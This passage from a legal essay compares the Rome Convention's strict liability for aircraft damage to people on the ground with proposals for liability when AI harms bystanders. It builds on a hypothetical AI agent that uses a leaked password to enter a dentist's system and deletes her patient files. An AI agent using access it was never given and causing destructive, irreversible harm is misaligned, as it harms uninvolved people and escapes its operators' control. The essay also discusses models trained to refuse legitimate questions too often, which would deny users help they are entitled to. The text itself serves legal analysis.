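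The paper lists the Rome Convention among its references, but it analyses the Warsaw and Montreal conventions on passengers and cargo and does not discuss Article 2 of the Rome Convention. That article answers part of the objection. Only a person or company can be the operator, so a court would look for whoever was using the aircraft, however much the software decided. Stovold and Wilson (2026), in *Autonomous aircraft and the Montreal Convention 1999*, similarly argue that liability to passengers attaches to the carrier, whatever technology it uses. They expect litigation to concentrate on how carriers, manufacturers and software developers share the cost. Kazakhstan's position is stronger on that question, since the treaties leave it to national law.

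Kazakhstan also had reason to think the matter was becoming urgent. In 2015 ICAO's lawyers thought it highly unlikely that remotely piloted aircraft would carry passengers in the foreseeable future. Stovold and Wilson report that by March 2025 China's aviation regulator had certified the first operators of pilotless passenger aircraft, for flights such as sightseeing.

Most delegations that spoke at the Assembly agreed the subject mattered, according to ICAO's *Report of the Legal Commission on the General Section* (2025). They referred the paper to an existing secretariat study group on pilotless aircraft, so the proposal did not become a separate work item. One delegation thought it was too soon to tell whether international harmonisation was the right solution, because the technology and national liability laws needed time to mature. ICAO's *Review of the General Work Programme of the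 Legal Committee* (2026) lists pilotless aircraft as a general item but has no item on autonomous liability.

The Legal Committee met again in Montreal from 26 to 30 October 2026. ICAO's list of papers for the meeting includes one from the Dominican Republic on harmonising the law for unmanned aircraft. The committee confirmed that ICAO should continue its work on how the Chicago Convention and other existing instruments apply to aircraft with no pilot on board, according to the press release in ATC News, *ICAO prepares international legal framework for transformative changes in civil aviation* (2026). The aim is to avoid fragmented national rules. The release mentions no new liability treaty. The committee's proposals now go to ICAO's Council.

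### Who pays for defective software?

Section 76 of Britain's Civil Aviation Act also imposes strict liability for damage on the ground, but without a cap. In *Aviation Autonomy* (20 May 2026), the Law Commission, the law reform body for England and Wales, concluded that this liability rule will continue to work for remotely piloted and autonomous aircraft, and it proposed no replacement. It also thought that the remote pilot's safety duties should broadly pass to the operator once nobody can intervene in a flight.

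The Law Commission's recommendations on civil liability deal with narrower problems. Section 76 bars nuisance and trespass claims only if the flight complied with air navigation orders. Those orders may have nothing to do with the intrusion, and many of the rules that do limit it are in other legislation. The Commission would protect drone operators only if they follow the rules that matter to the person below, such as height limits. It also wants companies that manage drone traffic to have arrangements to cover their own liability.

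On insurance, the commissioners asked the government to consider operational risk, war risk, access to incident data, and flights in which one pilot oversees several drones. Some of those they consulted thought insurance requirements should depend on the risk of an operation rather than the aircraft's weight. Caps based on weight, like those in the Rome system, also work poorly for fleets. If a faulty update brought down 50 of the courier's drones over one city, the 1952 text would apply a separate cap to each aircraft, for a total of $2 million at ICAO's rate. Under the General Risks Convention, a courier that proved it was not at fault would owe no more than the cap for its heaviest drone, about $1 million, if a court treated the crashes as one event.

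The commissioners left the liability of manufacturers and software developers to a separate review of product liability, which they began in 2025. Leloudas and Bulut consider that liability the main problem in *Unmanned Aircraft Systems and Strict Product Liability in the UK* (*Air and Space Law*, 2026). They argue that as software takes over from pilots, defective products replace human error as the main source of accidents. Section 76 makes operators pay for those defects, but they argue that relying on it alone undermines product safety because nobody has to examine the product itself.

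The obvious answer is recourse under section 76, which entitles an owner who is liable only because of the strict rule to an indemnity from anyone else who is legally liable for the damage. The pedestrian gets her money first, and the companies then argue about the software among themselves. The courier is better placed for that argument than she is, because it chose the supplier, can negotiate an indemnity in advance and has the flight records. The Law Commission also recommends compulsory flight data recorders on autonomous drones. These are meant for accident investigators, but their data could help show what went wrong if the courier can obtain it.

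However, recourse works only if the supplier is liable to someone, and Leloudas and Bulut argue that the Consumer Protection Act 1987, Britain's main strict liability law for defective products, fits digital products badly. It is unclear whether software alone counts as a "product". Liability depends on a defect at the time of supply, but a program may change later through updates or further learning. The claimant also has to prove the defect, which may be impractical with an AI system. An operator seeking an indemnity under section 76 would face the same problems, and the supplier's contract may cap its liability at the fees it received.

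These are good reasons to reform product liability, as Leloudas and Bulut propose, but they don't justify making the pedestrian prove a software defect before anyone pays her. The extra burden on operators may be manageable. A 2009 Australian government review, which ICAO cites, found no evidence that strict, uncapped liability was holding back aviation or making premiums unsustainable. That review predates commercial drone delivery, though, and a small courier has less power than an airline to make its suppliers accept the risk.

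## Could the same rule cover harm to bystanders from AI outside aviation?

No published proposal appears to use the Rome Convention as the template for AI liability in general. Several proposals have similar parts, but they take them from nuclear law or ordinary tort law.

Suppose a retailer in Spain pays an Irish company to use an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on computers with little supervision. The retailer tells the agent to find cheaper suppliers. The agent runs on the Irish company's servers and uses a model from a Californian developer. During the search, it finds a password left on a public web page and uses it to enter the records system of a dentist in Nairobi. While trying to copy a price list, it deletes her patient files, which costs her $200,000 in repairs and missed work. She has never dealt with the user (the retailer), the deployer (the Irish company) or the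 developer.

### Proposals with similar parts

In October 2020 the European Parliament sent the European Commission a draft regulation that made operators of high-risk AI strictly liable. A system counted as high-risk if, while running autonomously, it had a significant potential to cause harm that people could not reasonably expect. The draft covered injury, property damage and immaterial harm that led to a verifiable economic loss, according to IISTL's *EU Parliament suggests civil liability regulation for artificial intelligence* (2020), a post from Swansea University's shipping law institute. It capped compensation at €2 million for death and injury and €1 million for property and economic loss, and it made insurance compulsory. Operators of other AI systems were liable only if they were at fault, but they had to prove they were not.

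The Commission never proposed that regulation. In 2022 it proposed a weaker AI Liability Directive, which would have kept fault-based liability and made evidence easier to obtain, but withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gap with Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, amid renewed calls for legislation. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, cover software but exclude data that the victim uses for work, so they would not cover the dentist's files even if she practised in Madrid.

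*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) borrows from the law on nuclear power stations. Developers of the most advanced models would be strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Nobody else would be liable for these events. Developers would have to carry insurance, and their liability would be capped.

| | Rome Convention | Parliament's 2020 text | Trout |
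|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The operator | The operators, including whoever runs the system behind the scenes | The developer |
| Harm covered | Ground damage by a foreign aircraft | Harm in the EU from high-risk AI | Catastrophes and near misses |
| Cap | Set by weight | Two fixed amounts | Well above what the developer could pay on its own |
| Insurance | Each state decides | Compulsory | Compulsory |
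| Other claims | Barred against the operator, open against the manufacturer | Product liability and contract claims stay open | Barred |

The American proposals focus on the developer. The discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). It would protect the same people as the Rome Convention but make a different party pay. According to the sponsors' announcement, states could add stronger protections, so the bill would not be an exclusive remedy (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would also make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm done by their agents (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability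 proposal*, 2026).

A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risk, would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or the absence of human control.

### What replaces "in flight"?

For an agent, the nearest equivalent of a flight is the period in which it can act on computers by itself. This begins when someone gives it a task and access, and ends when someone withdraws the access. The rule could then cover damage to any system the agent had no permission to use, including the dentist's.

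Such a trigger would leave out a lot of harm. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026), a study of liability for cross-border AI harm, gives the example of an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to a bribery scandal. He was a bystander, but the harm came from words, not from anything an agent did to his property. The trigger would also exclude a burglary by someone who learned to pick locks from a chatbot, because a person did the damage.

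The Convention's exclusion for lawful passage is harder to transfer because air traffic regulations are compulsory and fairly uniform, while the instructions that websites give to automated visitors are mostly voluntary. Agents load public web pages all the time, and site owners pay for the traffic, much as people near an airport put up with noise. Copying Article 1 would deny the owners compensation as long as the agent obeyed the rules.

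Trout's trigger would probably exclude the dentist. He suggests defining critical occurrences by money lost, type of technical failure, type of threat or what the event affects, such as critical infrastructure. Deleting one dentist's files could qualify only if it nearly led to something much worse. The SAFE AI Act's wording fits her case better, though the word "unintended" could lead to a dispute over what the developer or the retailer wanted. Under the Rome Convention, intent matters to the victim only if she wants to remove the cap.

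### Is the operator the developer, the deployer or the user?

The retailer was using the agent, so under Article 2 it would be the operator unless the party that gave it the right to use the agent kept control of navigation. The Irish company gave it that right, and also decides which tools the agent may use, runs it on its own servers and can stop it mid-task. A court applying Article 2 by analogy could therefore treat the Irish company as the operator.

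The same reasoning might apply to the developer, which let the Irish company use its model. If the developer runs the model on its own computers, it can also cut off access. Aircraft rarely raise this problem of divided control, because one company usually sets the course. Here the retailer chose the goal, the Irish company chose the permissions, and the developer's training produced an agent that would try a stranger's password.

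Trout would make the developer pay. He cites economic research finding that developers can usually prevent harm most cheaply, and that users and deployers can do less to prevent it as models become more autonomous. Nuclear law, however, makes the power company pay and protects the reactor's manufacturer. Trout adopts the structure of that law but puts liability on the developer, the company that most resembles the manufacturer.

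Tran is less confident that any single party is the right one. Nuclear operators are large firms that can absorb a loss, but the companies that build products on AI models may be start-ups, especially in poorer countries. Tran thinks it is close to infeasible to find the right party in such a fragmented industry. The Future of Life Institute's bill exempts deployers and users, and voids contracts that make them reimburse the developer. If a developer releases its model for anyone to download, the bill also makes the developer strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any later version. Article 2 would suggest that the developer is not liable, because a developer has no control over a copy running on someone else's computer.

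For a hosted agent like the one in Nairobi, the Parliament's answer is the best of these. It treated both the system's user and the provider of its continuing technical support as operators, and made them jointly liable. The dentist could then collect from whichever company she found first or whichever had the money. The retailer should probably be exempt unless it told the agent to break in, because it can't inspect the model or easily insure against what it does.

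The dentist still has to identify someone to sue. A wrecked aircraft has a registration mark, and the Convention lets victims sue the registered owner, but she may have only a network address belonging to a cloud provider. A presumption against the owner would not help her unless she could trace the AI agent to the company that runs it.

### What replaces weight?

The Convention's drafters used weight because it was easy to check and somewhat related to damage. The closest substitute for AI is the computing power used to train a model. But computing power is a poor guide to harm, because a small model with an administrator's password can destroy more than a large one that can only read web pages.

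Access would be a better measure. A lawmaker could set a low cap for agents that only read public pages, a higher one for agents that can spend money or change files, and the highest for those connected to hospitals or power grids. But an aircraft's certified weight stays the same during a flight, whereas the agent acquired its access to the dentist's system during the task. The cap would have to depend on the access it obtained, which makes premiums harder to calculate.

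The Parliament avoided the problem by using fixed amounts. These would cover the dentist's loss, but each amount is a limit on the combined claims of everyone harmed by the same operation of the same system. If the agent wiped the files of 400 businesses in one operation and each lost €200,000, the claims would total €80 million. Like the Rome Convention, the draft would reduce the claims in proportion. To fit its €1 million cap, each business would receive €2,500.

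### How does she prove what happened?

Strict liability frees a victim from proving fault, but she still has to prove causation. This is easy if an aircraft engine has fallen into her home. It is harder for the dentist whose files are gone, because the login used a valid password and the Irish company holds the records that could identify the agent.

A bystander harmed by an AI agent would need a law that requires companies to log what their agents do, lets courts order them to disclose the logs, and creates a presumption against any company that failed to keep them. The European Commission's abandoned AI Liability Directive included disclosure orders and a presumption of causation in some cases. The Rome Convention has no such provisions because its drafters did not need them.

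Two other provisions would help. Under Article 7 of the Convention, if several aircraft jointly cause damage, each counts as having caused it and each operator is liable. The same rule would suit a case in which two AI agents interfere with each other and a stranger loses data. Ramakrishnan notes the second provision in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*: California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system acted autonomously.

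Losses that follow from the initial damage would be harder to recover. If one of the dentist's patients reacts badly to a drug because her allergy record was deleted, the Irish company would argue that her injury does not meet Article 1's requirement that it be a direct consequence of the deletion.

### Which court hears the claim?

Under Article 20, the dentist would sue in Kenya if the damage occurred there. If her files were on a rented server in Frankfurt, the Irish company could argue that the damage occurred in Germany. A treaty on AI should define the place of damage as the place where the victim lives or works.

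A treaty could help her more than the Rome Convention helps people on the ground because the Irish company, unlike an airline that flies to Kenya, may have no office or assets there. Irish courts generally enforce a foreign judgment against a company only if it was present in that country or took part in the case, so without a treaty she would probably have to sue in Ireland. The Parliament's draft would not have helped her because it applied only to harm on EU territory. Conflict of Laws, a website on cross-border litigation, notes that the draft also barred the parties from choosing another country's law for strict liability claims.

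The rule works less well if one fault harms people in forty countries, because their courts cannot easily share out a single capped sum. The nuclear conventions deal with this by sending claims to the country where the accident happened, but for an AI agent that might mean the country where the servers are. That would be convenient for the companies, but people harmed elsewhere would find it expensive to sue.

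Tran also doubts that rival powers would agree on any of this. Competition between the United States and China gives each a reason to protect its own developers and leave foreign victims to bear the losses. The dentist would most need these two governments to agree, because the largest developers are in their countries.

### Do the reasons for protecting people on the ground apply?

Two of the reasons from 1933 apply at least as strongly here. The dentist is in a weaker position than the companies, and she has even less chance of proving negligence than a crash victim does. Aviation authorities investigate air disasters and publish their findings, but nobody might investigate her loss.

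The argument from new and special dangers is weaker. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous AI capabilities to spread until courts find it hard to call them abnormally dangerous, as happened with flying in *Crosby*. Even then, fault would still be difficult to prove.

The remaining reason, that aircraft operators owe strict liability in return for flying over private land, does not apply. The dentist can lock her system, and most countries make it a crime to enter it without permission. In that respect, her claim against an intruder is stronger than a householder's claim against a lawful flight.

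The dentist, however, could have protected herself by keeping backups and changing a leaked password, whereas a householder can do nothing about a falling engine. If the rule reduced her compensation if she had been careless, as Article 6 does, the companies would argue about her security instead of their own. A lawmaker could limit the reduction to reckless victims, roughly as the General Risks Convention does.

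### Strict liability or negligence?

In 2024, Abungu and a co-author rejected the usual analogies for AI liability. They preferred reversing the burden of proof, so that the company has to show it was careful, as airlines do when passengers sue. The rule for passengers goes back to the Warsaw Convention. For people on the ground, only the General Risks Convention reverses the burden, and only above its strict-liability layer. Aviation law therefore supports a reversed burden for an AI company's customers and a stricter rule for bystanders such as the dentist.

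A lawyer replied on the same forum that disputing fault costs too much when a claim is small. Even if the Irish company has the burden of proof, the dentist has to answer the company's evidence. If experts on AI training cost her $150,000, a $200,000 claim is hardly worth bringing.

Ramakrishnan makes the fullest case for negligence. He argues that the models behind today's AI systems have many uses, and that much of their benefit goes to people who never pay the developer. Strict liability makes the developer pay all the costs of its model although it collects only part of the benefits, so it may withhold useful capabilities. For example, a user may ask about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever someone uses the answer for self-harm, it will train the model to refuse too often. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if giving the answer was unjustified. He adds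 that developers would struggle to insure against such a wide range of possible misuse.

The law professor Gabriel Weil favours strict liability, and would use grants, tax credits and prizes to encourage beneficial AI. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research group, argues that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy does not change the decision about the medicine, because the developer keeps the money either way and still avoids a lawsuit by refusing. A subsidy precise enough to change that decision would be very hard to run.

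Ramakrishnan is right about the medicine, but the dentist's case is different. With the medicine, the worry is that fear of liability will stop a model from giving people useful information. If that fear stops agents from using passwords they find on the web, nobody loses much. Most of his best examples involve a person who misuses what a model provides, and the trigger described above would exclude them.

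When a model plainly malfunctions, Ramakrishnan's own proposal comes closer to the Rome Convention's strict liability. He would let a jury infer the developer's negligence from the malfunction alone, and he mentions a stronger version in which the developer has to disprove negligence. He would also widen the duty of care to cover economic loss when a model does something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, such as breaking into the dentist's system. But she would still face the expense of a dispute over the developer's precautions, which strict liability would spare her.

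The 1952 drafters also worried about suppressing a useful industry, so they capped liability. Each approach makes some people bear losses from an activity that benefits others. Negligence leaves the losses with victims who cannot prove fault, a cap leaves them with victims of large disasters, and Weil's plan passes them to taxpayers. Weil's plan is the fairest of the three because taxpayers as a group share in the benefits, but it needs a legislature willing to spend the money.

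### Does a cap make insurance possible?

Trout argues that without a cap premiums would be prohibitive, because the risks are large and uncertain and insurers charge extra for uncertainty. He thinks victims would lose little from a cap, since a developer's assets limit what it can pay anyway. If the cap is well above those assets and the developer must carry insurance, victims could collect more than they would from an uninsured developer with unlimited liability. He suggests that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful.

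He also expects insurers to improve safety. They would have to pool their money to cover such risks, so they would not undercut one another and would all want to prevent losses. In the American nuclear industry, the insurance pool sends engineers to inspect plants and gives the owners its recommendations.

Finding enough insurance would be difficult. The highest cap in the 2009 aviation treaties is 700 million SDR, or about $945 million. The American nuclear scheme provides about $16 billion for an accident, most of it from charges that all reactor owners would pay afterwards. Both amounts are far below Trout's $200 billion cap, so a developer would have to cover most of it from its own assets. Tran observes that private insurance works best when risks are foreseeable and losses are limited. In Europe, the nuclear conventions require at least €700 million from private insurance, then €500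 million from the state and €300 million from the member states together. If an accident did €10 billion of damage, these minimum amounts would cover 15 per cent.

A cap therefore makes harm like the dentist's easier to insure, but when losses exceed the available insurance, it mostly determines who bears them. Trout proposes that governments reinsure or indemnify the risks that private insurers cannot take. Tran warns that such schemes let companies keep the profits while the public pays for the losses, and that they may make companies less careful.

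The General Risks Convention's two layers of liability would work better for the range in between. A developer or deployer would owe damages up to an insured amount without proof of fault, and any damages above that amount unless it proved it had been careful.

No such rule can recover more than the company has. LawAI's commentary suggests making developers face consequences earlier, when a system causes limited harm in a way that shows a catastrophe was reasonably likely. Suppose the agent that wiped the dentist's files could as easily have wiped a hospital's. Under this approach, the company would pay more than her $200,000 while it still had the money and could change the agent. The Rome Convention has no equivalent, because it compensates only for damage that has occurred.
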